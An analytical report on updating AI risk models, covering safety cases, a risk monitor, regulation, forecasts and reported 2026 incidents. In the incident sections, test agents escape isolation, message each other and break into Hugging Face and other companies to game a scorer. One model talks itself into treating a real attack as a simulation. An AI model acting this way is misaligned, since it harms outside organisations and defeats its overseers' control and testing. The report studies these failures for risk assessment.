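The safeguards initially add two days, so the uplift is $12.3 million and the developer releases the assistant. Some months later the red team has become faster, and the safeguards add only one day. The uplift rises to $36.2 million, well above the threshold, although nobody has reported any harm. The developer must now strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

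Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working throughout deployment because far more people can look for weaknesses after release than before it, and some will share what they find. The hours the red team spends are also fairly direct evidence of how long the safeguards delay attackers, so repeated measurement improves the estimate of that delay. The estimate still has some transfer error because the red team members are not real attackers. The safety case requires members who are more skilled than the average novice, are well paid for success and own no shares in the company, which is meant to keep that error on the cautious side.

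### How quickly the developer has to react

Recalculation helps only if the developer can act before much harm occurs. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary, and test it by simulating safeguards that suddenly fail completely. Risk then rises gradually because novices still need time to make progress. In their example, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that reacts within one month stays below it.

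The invented figures show why the delay exists. If the safeguards add two days to each day's work, someone who has worked for two months has made as much progress as an unhindered person makes in 20 days. If the safeguards then failed, a third month would bring that person's chance of success to about 1.4%, compared with 0.5% if the safeguards had kept working and 4.5% if they had never existed.

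The simulation assumes that the failure does not attract new attempts. News of the failure might well attract them, which would shorten the three months. Clymer and colleagues accept that a one-month response would be too slow for harms that a person could cause within days, and they leave such cases to future work.

### What the red team's results cannot correct

In the invented example, the chance of success grew with the square of time. Suppose it instead grows in proportion to time, at a rate that gives the same $172.5 million of harm without safeguards. Safeguards that triple the time needed would then cut the harm only to a third, or $57.5 million. The uplift would be $50.6 million, and the assistant should not have passed.

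No amount of red-teaming would expose this mistake, because the red team's results are equally probable whichever curve is right. Recalculating every week would not expose it either, because the developer would apply the same unverified linking function each time.

The other inputs from experts have the same weakness. If there were 100 attempts a year instead of 50, the original uplift would have been $24.6 million, which is above the threshold. The developer also has a reason to revise these inputs when a result is inconvenient. After the uplift rose to $36.2 million, the developer could bring it back down to $18.1 million by lowering the estimate to 25 attempts a year, without changing the safeguards. Recording the experts' estimates before release, and changing them only when new evidence bears on them, would make such a revision easier to spot.

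Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say some of its assumptions are false. They argue that developers can err on the side of caution in each assumption, and that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

It isn't always obvious whether a high or low estimate is more cautious. For what novices can do without AI, a low estimate is more cautious, because the developer subtracts this baseline when calculating uplift. In the example, doubling the baseline would cut the original uplift from $12.3 million to $5.4 million.

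Their answer is stronger for detecting change than for judging whether a system is safe enough. When the extra time fell from two days to one, expected harm rose by a factor of 2.25 with the squared curve and would have risen by a factor of 1.5 with the straight one. Either curve gives a warning, but whether the assistant was acceptable in the first place depends on which curve is used.

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that safety cases for AI treat a system as safe because tests at release found nothing wrong. Their criticism is aimed mainly at earlier work, including a 2024 framework by Clymer. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. Clymer and colleagues' 2025 example extends testing past release, but it starts from a finished assistant with dangerous abilities. A fuller safety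 case would also cover earlier choices, such as what to leave out of the training data.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. A number that updates every day could make such a safety case look better supported than it is.

### Hidden risk states in CENTRY

In *CENTRY*, a monitor revises its risk estimates for an AI system's datasets, hardware and algorithms after every interaction. It observes only what the system receives and does, and it rates each component's risk from 0 to 1. A rating above its budget can lead to an intervention, such as removing a data source, limiting computing power or requiring human approval.

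The likelihood comes from a statistical model of the behaviour each hidden state tends to produce. The monitor learns this model largely from the interactions themselves, so nobody has to label each one as harmful or harmless. To connect the hidden states to real causes, developers can also train the monitor on cases where controlled experiments, audits or incident investigations provide evidence of the cause. They treat a new case as provisional until other evidence supports the monitor's explanation, so that the monitor doesn't learn from its own guesses.

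If the learned likelihood is wrong, more data can make the estimate worse. Suppose a customer-service chatbot sometimes quotes the wrong refund rules, and the cause is equally likely to be outdated documents or a faulty algorithm. Either fault would produce the error in 2% of conversations, so the conversations alone cannot distinguish them, and the probability of each should stay at 50%. But the monitor's learned error rates are 2% for the documents and, mistakenly, 1% for the algorithm. Its estimate of the probability that the documents are the cause therefore rises to 88% after 500 conversations with ten errors, and to 98% after 1,000 conversations with 20 errors.

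Replacing the documents and checking whether the errors stop would show whether the documents are responsible. *CENTRY* accepts that behaviour alone may not identify the responsible component, and its database can hold the results of such changes as evidence.

The monitor also scores how unexpected each interaction was by taking the negative logarithm of the probability it had predicted for that interaction. *CENTRY* does not treat this score as a measure of danger. A medical chatbot that always recommended the same harmful dose would soon become predictable and score low, and a strange but harmless joke would score high.

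One of the framework's formal guarantees is that the risks from datasets, hardware and algorithms will all stay within budget over a given period with a chosen probability. It holds only if the monitor's estimates of the chance of exceeding each budget are accurate to within a known margin. If the permitted chance of failure is 9% over 30 steps, an even split allows each of the three components 0.1% per step. Confirming a chance that small would take about 3,000 comparable cases without a violation, by the formula for clean driving records. It would also require knowing the true risk in each case, which *CENTRY* assumes is generally hidden.

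The paper says that developers must establish this accuracy separately for each deployment. It supports the framework with proofs and an illustrative example, but does not test it on a deployed system.

### When failures turn into harm

A more observable quantity is the share of an AI system's failures that people catch in time. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, build their risk model around it:

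expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, and E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The middle term is the probability that a failure leads to harm when the level of automation is A. Srivastava and Sah assume that a failed output causes harm if and only if it takes effect. The middle term then equals the share of failures that take effect, which an organisation could measure.

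In the paper's invented example, a lender's AI system decides 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. With almost no human review, 85% of failures take effect and the expected loss is $1.275 million a month. If reviewers catch enough failures that only 15% take effect, the expected loss falls to $225,000 a month.

For updating, the paper offers a version of Bayes' rule:

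P(H | F, A) ∝ P(F | H) × P(A | H) × P(H)

It doesn't estimate any of these terms from data. The risk model assumes that harm happens only after a failure, so P(F | H) must equal 1 and adds no information. P(A | H) describes how automated the systems in harmful incidents were, which is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all comparable decisions such systems made. If 80 of 100 harmful incidents involved highly automated systems and those systems made 80% of comparable decisions, automation made no difference to the rate of harm. If they made only 20% of the decisions, harm was 16 times as frequent per decision in the highly automated systems as in the others.

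The lender could learn more by counting its own failures, with the beta formula that nuclear analysts use for pumps. Suppose it gives the 85% estimate the weight of ten earlier failures, then records 30 failures, of which 12 take effect. The updated share is

(8.5 + 12) / (10 + 30) ≈ 51%

and the expected loss falls from $1.275 million to about $769,000 a month. This update needs no linking function, but it does need complete records. Staff know about the failures they caught, whereas an error that slipped through may never come to light. If the lender had missed half of the failures that took effect, the true share in the new data would be 57%, not 40%.

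A single loss tells us little about how likely a failure was, as the only real event in the paper shows. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, then solve the formula for the probability of failure and get 98%. But the formula gives an average loss over many software releases, and the $440 million loss came from one failed release. That loss could have been the same even if such releases failed only once in 100 times.

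The stronger oversight that Srivastava and Sah propose would save about $367 million per release on average if the chance of failure were 98%, but only $3.75 million if it were 1%.

The paper leaves testing on real data to future work. According to the paper, this would require more than 500 incidents from several industries, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, and the number of deployments those incidents came from. It would also require records of failures that people caught, which aviation collects through a well-established confidential reporting system but AI operators keep less consistently.

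### OpenAI's proposal for training

Safety cases can also cover training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

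The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment. Under the guidelines, developers monitor certain quantities and set limits on them. For example, they should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a level that blocks further progress. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes other ways to stop a run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, and the company must have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem could invalidate the safety case.

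None of these triggers requires an estimate of expected harm, so a wrong linking function cannot keep training going after an unanswered alert. But the triggers don't measure how much risk remains while training continues, and someone still has to judge where to set each limit.

The guidelines also address the danger of safety that exists only on paper. 卜 reports that a member of another team must write a dissent that looks for gaps in the argument, and that every senior leader on the review can veto the run. These reviewers still work for the company, although its internal oversight bodies can also see the safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

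OpenAI's leaders later proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. If a limit relied on perplexity alone, a model could become much more capable through better reasoning without triggering a new review.

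## Developers' risk reports after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each learned that AI agents being tested had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies changed their safeguards, and Anthropic also raised a published risk rating from "very low" to "low". The rating change is one of the few public examples of a developer revising a risk assessment because of real events.

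### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents began getting around the isolation on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, and it disclosed this the next day.

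METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to trick the program that scored their work.

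METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more weight on their search for solutions to copy. The difference affects how far a risk model should generalize from the incident. Few tasks have a solution stored on another company's servers, but most automated tests have a scorer, so agents with the motive METR describes would have a reason to cheat in many more settings.

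OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In May, agents left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed both. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the same kind of evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. They closed off the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages. Nuclear analysts would have treated these events as precursors and calculated how close each had come to a serious breach.

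OpenAI calls the July attack "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. Such behaviour may well be rare in any single run, but there were so many runs that agents escaped their limits every month from May to July.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model, Claude, had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs affected three organisations. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

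Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

| Assumption behind the tests | What contradicted it |
|---|---|
| Agents in separate runs work alone (OpenAI) | About 1,200 agents shared messages and discoveries |
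| Agents can use the software store only to install software (OpenAI) | They used it to communicate and to reach the internet |
| Test machines have no internet connection (Anthropic) | Claude reached real companies in six runs |
| Somebody will soon notice a breach (both) | Anthropic found its first incidents about three months late |

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. OpenAI concluded that its own incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). These diagnoses lead to different updates because an operational failure mostly changes the estimated chance that a test environment has a gap, whereas an alignment failure also changes the estimated chance that a model will exploit one.

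### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on all its models. Each card describes how the new model changes the latest Risk Report. The ratings below are for the risk that a misaligned model contributes to a catastrophe.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Risk report on Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
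| 30 June | System card for Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| 24 July | System card for Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| 14 August | Risk Report on all models | Low |
| 1 September | System card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, attributes the new rating to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the August report as saying that the company's arguments "likely still support" the old rating.

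The July and September cards are only partly comparable, because they cover different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 based its rating on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had rated very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no worrying new traits. The September model was more capable than Opus 5 and scored slightly worse in a broad test of misaligned behaviour. It was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The two cards alone do not show how much of the change came from the new model.

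The August report is a better comparison because it covered models that existed on 15 July, before either company had disclosed an incident. These included Mythos 5, from the same generation as Fable 5. The comparison still isn't exact, because the report also covered "Model 2", an unreleased system slightly more capable than Mythos 5.

The terms "very low" and "low" have no numerical definitions. Suppose "very low" meant a yearly risk below 1 in 1,000. A rise from 0.9 to 1.1 in 1,000 would then change the label, but a larger rise from 0.2 to 0.8 would not. The spring and June assessments had both reported increases within "very low", so the step to "low" may have been small. The same terms have also described different quantities. In May, Anthropic (2026) called catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 "low" in a summary that also covered weapons and automated research.

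Another weakness of rating models by comparison is that an error in the first rating carries over to every model compared with it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique published on LessWrong, objects that Opus 4.8 inherited Mythos Preview's risk profile because its capabilities did not exceed that model's.

The rating rose because of a few severe events that the routine monitoring records did not include. In those records, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored cases of internal use.

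The August report also reassessed biological and chemical weapons. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a retroactive downgrade for known weapons, after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters. The company was correcting a risk estimate that had been too low when it was published. It could make this correction without anyone having been hurt, because the strength of the filters was itself a parameter in the estimate.

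### A risk model with words for values

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains how Anthropic's August report divides the expected harm from misalignment into three parts. The first comes from people or AI systems that deliberately engineer misalignment. The second comes from misalignment that arises by itself but causes harm by a route the company hasn't considered. The third comes from eight listed pathways, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

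Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment for the eight pathways. It treats the risk from each kind as the product of the chance that it exists, the harm it would cause if nothing stopped it, and the chance that safeguards fail.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if unchecked | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in all settings | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
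| Unknown and severe, in some settings | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with chance) | Low |

Much of the table depends on the claim that models probably cannot hide misbehaviour from Anthropic's oversight. If they could, Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment would be weaker evidence that there is none, and the company's safeguards would be less likely to work. The claim is like the shared electrical panel in the reactor example, whose failure disables both pumps.

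Suppose an analyst estimates that, if models cannot hide, the chance of severe misalignment is 1% and the chance that safeguards fail is 10%. If models can hide, the analyst raises those estimates to 5% and 80%. The chance of uncontained misalignment is then 0.1% in the first case and 4% in the second. If the analyst's probability that models can hide rises from 1% to 10%, the overall chance more than triples, from about 0.14% to 0.49%. If a report gives these estimates in words instead of numbers, readers cannot calculate how much doubt about whether models can hide should change the overall risk.

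Describing risk in words does let Anthropic show where an incident matters. According to the post, the company argued that severe misalignment would be easy to notice, but wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made it less confident of this. It also acknowledged that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

After the incidents, the August report still lists essentially the same eight pathways as Anthropic's Risk Report of February. None of them clearly describes an agent that attacks an outside company to get a better test score. The list may still be adequate, because it covers catastrophic harm and the July attacks caused none. But the omission is a reason to ask whether the same behaviour could cause a catastrophe if the target were a hospital or a power company.

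### Raising an estimate because of uncertainty

A developer can raise a risk rating while maintaining that the old arguments probably still hold, because greater uncertainty can raise the expected risk even when the central estimate stays the same. The Next Web describes the higher rating as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence, but an incident that makes a company less sure of its arguments is new evidence.

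Suppose an analyst's uncertainty about the yearly chance of a catastrophe follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviation σ. Then

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

With a median of 1 in 10,000 and σ = 1, the mean is about 1.6 in 10,000. If an incident doubles σ to 2 without changing the median, the mean rises to about 7.4 in 10,000. The analyst still thinks the most serious possibilities are improbable, but they now contribute much more to the mean.

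Anthropic's explanation is therefore coherent, but it would be easier to check if the company had published a range both before and after the incidents. Readers could then see whether the central estimate had also moved.

### A higher rate or a new path

After a severe incident, an analyst could update a numerical model by raising the rate of a path it already contained. Suppose the analyst was 90% confident that breaches like the one at Hugging Face happen once in ten years across the industry, and assigned the other 10% to a rate of once a year. The chance of at least one breach in a given year is about 10% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher. After a year with a breach, the probability of the higher rate rises from 10% to 42%, and the expected rate rises from 0.19 to about 0.48 breaches a year.

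That result depends heavily on the prior. An analyst who had started with 1% for the higher rate would end with only 6%.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that two disclosures in nine days show that the risk is real but do not establish an industry pattern. The number of disclosures also depends on which developers have looked for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents only because it went back through old records, so a developer that has reported none may not have looked.

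Anthropic's figures seem to give a rate, since six runs out of 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000. But four of the six hit the same organisation during the same test, so they are not independent. The total also covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, which may be many more than those with an open connection to real targets. A better model would be

chance of a breach = chance of an open connection × chance that the model then attacks a real system

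If only 2,000 runs had such a connection, the second factor would be about 0.3%. Repairing the connections would greatly reduce the first factor but not change the second, which would matter again after the next mistake.

Anthropic had in effect set the first factor to zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero, so people have to notice the false assumption and change the model.

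The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked together, so a risk model needs a new path as well as a higher rate to account for it. Suppose a breach requires two separate discoveries, and each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. If the agents work alone, the chance that any of them makes both is about 0.1%. If they share what they find, the chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 63%, so the chance of a breach is about 40%. The risk is 400 times higher, although no agent is more capable. A model that assumed isolated agents would badly underestimate the risk even if its figure for a single agent were exact. METR found that OpenAI's agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

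Neither revision includes an estimate of the risk of a similar breach by OpenAI's products. In a test OpenAI created after the attack, running a model with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also found that its automatic review system for products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI designed these tests knowing what had gone wrong, so they may overstate how well the same safeguards would stop a different attack.

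### The case for judgement in words

A count of incidents leaves out most of what investigators learned. Anthropic's three incidents involved three different models, and they suggest different faults and different repairs. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

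An expert can use such details immediately, while a numerical model may need new variables first. But three cases give even an expert little evidence. If the models' age had no effect on their responses, the newest of the three would still have behaved best a third of the time. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few uncontrolled cases.

A numerical estimate would also risk the false precision that Ziosi and colleagues warned about, because the probability of the higher rate after the breach was 6% or 42% depending on the prior. A company that publishes a rating of "low" and explains its doubts may inform readers better than one that publishes an estimate of 0.48 breaches a year.

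Verbal ratings are hard to prove wrong, as Murray and colleagues objected. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". Two people who accept that phrase could still give estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that differ a hundredfold. A developer can also decide after an incident how much it should count. The developer could reduce that freedom without inventing precise probabilities by stating in advance what range each word covers and which kinds of incident would change the rating.

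### Changed estimates and changed safeguards

OpenAI responded mainly by changing its safeguards. On 20 July it blocked the evaluation and cut off most of the test agents' access to the internet. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack and of models derived from it. Any restart requires restrictions and review for each type of work. OpenAI has also promised stronger isolation, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning, changes to their training and a central process for handling incidents. It later added plans for safety cases.

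A pause reduces exposure, because a model that isn't running cannot attack anyone. But it does not show how dangerous the company now thinks an hour of running would be, since the company might stop because its estimate has risen sharply, or because it is unsure and a short stop has little downside.

OpenAI did revise a general assumption about cyberattacks, and now advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. Like the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, this is a reason to revisit the number of attempts in SaferAI's cyberattack models. OpenAI did not estimate a new number of attempts or new expected losses.

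Suppose a company estimated the yearly chance of a serious escape at 1 in 1,000. After an incident, it concludes that the chance had been 1 in 100, and it adds safeguards that reduce the chance tenfold. Its rating would then be the same as before the incident, although its first estimate was wrong by a factor of ten and the company now depends much more on the new safeguards. To see this, readers need the original estimate, the corrected one and the one after the new safeguards. Anthropic also changed its safeguards, and stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, so readers can't tell from its "low" rating how much it thinks the repairs reduced the risk.

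### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, covers several steps of updating risk models. It applies to AI models powerful enough to pose "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control.

Measure 3.3 requires developers to model these risks with methods that are at least state of the art, starting from written scenarios of how harm could occur. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability and severity, which may be in words. Under Measure 3.5, developers must monitor models after release to find out whether a risk has become unacceptable. They can do this through, for example, user feedback, incident reports and analysis of how people use the models.

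Measure 7.6 requires a developer to revise its report on a model when it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The measure's examples include a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model", so an incident at OpenAI could oblige Anthropic to reconsider its own report. For their most capable models on the market, developers must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

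These rules specify when to update, but not by how much. A developer could respond to an incident by adding a path to its risk model, raising a rate, or explaining why its rating should stay the same. The monitoring in Measure 3.5 concerns models already on the market, whereas the July incidents happened in tests. A research prototype that nobody planned to sell caused the worst of them, and it is less clear how far the code covers such a prototype.

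### Incident reports to governments

Measure 9.3 of the European code sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required incident reports since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require them from 1 January 2027.

| Rules | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| European code | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
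| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
| New York | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Most of it concerns deaths, injuries or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Nobody has reported an injury from the July incidents, so a developer could argue that it had no duty to report them.

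The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or of its model's role in it. If the European five-day limit applied to Anthropic's three cases, it would have run from 24 July, when the company identified them, even though the earliest occurred in April. A short deadline makes little difference if developers don't look for incidents. Measure 9.1 requires them to have methods for doing so, but analysts still could not treat the number of reports as the number of incidents.

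The public will see only part of this information. The European code requires developers to publish summaries of their reports only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. Large developers there must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries would be more relevant to incidents like those of July, but they are also confidential.

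Outside investigators have so far obtained much more through voluntary agreements. METR and Redwood's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the dates and questions the team could examine, and excluded the events of May and its own repair plans. It could also remove non-public information from the team's report, though METR said that no unmarked removal affected its conclusions. METR also disclosed that it had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

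Anthropic later agreed to a broader inquiry by METR, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. With this access, METR could find out why a model misbehaved and whether the planned fixes address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine both questions.

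To estimate a rate, outsiders would also need to know how many test runs each model went through and how many of those runs could reach real systems. Neither the European code nor the two state laws require developers to publish those counts. Similarly, American regulators collect reports of driverless-car crashes without requiring mileage figures.

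## A forecast of AI progress revised from new measurements

Readers of Anthropic's August report could not tell how much the company's estimate of risk had changed. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, makes its revisions easier to follow by publishing numbers and its reasons for changing them. Its main forecast is the arrival date of an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

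The date matters to judgements of risk because an AI that can do all of a developer's coding could speed up AI research and leave less time to prepare safeguards. It is not an estimate of harm, so a risk model would still need the probability that harm follows. When the group moved its forecast to a later date, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although the forecast contains no date for humanity's destruction.

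### METR's time horizon

The forecast has relied mainly on a measurement by METR. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this is a measure of difficulty, not of how long an AI can work alone. METR runs each system several times on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results:

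probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives a much shorter 80% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

METR has used the measure in its own risk judgements. For example, it cited a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes when it called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement. But the time horizon is only an indicator of what AI can do in a real job. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most real work is messier and depends on knowing the project. One of the measure's main creators, writing for METR (2026), complains that many people overstate its precision.

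In a March analysis, METR (2026) describes a mistake in its fitting procedure, a term that had made every curve too shallow. Removing the term lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Even with this correction, when the analyst counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better record on short tasks made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

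The tests also have a ceiling, like the hacking benchmarks in the cyberattack models. No task takes longer than 30 hours, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

### From a time horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the wait for a required horizon is

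waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

Suppose an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, and the current horizon is 12 hours. The horizon has to double about 7.4 times, which takes about 30 months at four months per doubling.

| Assumption changed | Waiting time | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 months | |
| Three work-years required instead of one | 35.9 months | +6.3 months |
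| 5.5 months per doubling instead of four | 40.6 months | +11.1 months |
| Current horizon 20% lower | 30.8 months | +1.3 months |

The forecast depends on the logarithm of the current horizon, so even large errors in the horizon have modest effects on the forecast date. METR found that using only its private tasks would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, which would make the forecast date about three months later.

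A correction can change the forecast more if it affects new systems more than old ones, because it then changes the trend too. Suppose an analyst had calculated the four-month doubling time from two systems released 24 months apart. If a correction lowered only the newer system's horizon by 20%, the doubling time would rise to 4.2 months and the total wait would grow by about three months, compared with 1.3 months if it lowered both horizons by 20%.

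### What the full model adds

The group's full model also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI speeding up its own development. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a simulation that runs many times with different parameter values. Some of those values come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

In the model, each doubling of the time horizon can also take more or less effort than the one before. Kokotajlo and Lifland, its two main forecasters, expect the doublings to get easier, because an AI that beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. An adapted version of the simple formula, again starting from a 12-hour horizon and a first doubling of four months, can show how much this matters.

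| Length of each doubling | Wait for one work-year | Wait for 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 41 months | 117 months |
| The same | 30 months | 57 months |
| 10% shorter than the last | 22 months | 31 months |

The two forecasters disagree about the required horizon, which they define at 80% reliability. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median was one year and Lifland's was 125 years. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland reported that raising the requirement from one year to 125 delays the automated coder by only 14 months in the full model. If the horizon doubled steadily every 4.5 months, the delay would be 31 months. The full model assumes that progress accelerates, so their disagreement changes the forecast much less than it would under steady doubling.

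The same assumption helps explain why Kokotajlo's dates are so early. If the 80% horizon started at Opus 4.6's 70 minutes and doubled every four months, it would reach one work-year in about September 2029. With his April parameters, the full model gives June 2028.

A METR researcher objects to this sensitivity in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In the AI Futures model, the parameter for how the difficulty of doublings changes could alone move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has eight parameters instead of 33. Complex models can be more accurate, but they are also easier to fit to noise.

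Past data do not determine the value of that parameter. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, as they would if doublings were getting easier. But in December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards another explanation, that companies had expanded reinforcement learning at a rapid pace they could not sustain. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones nobody expects to accelerate in this way.

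### A five-year revision with little new data

In April 2025 the group had published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, along with a timelines model. With Lifland's median parameters, one version of that model predicted that a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, would arrive in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicted December 2031.

| Source of the change | Approximate delay |
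|---|---|
| Early AI speeds up research less | 2 years |
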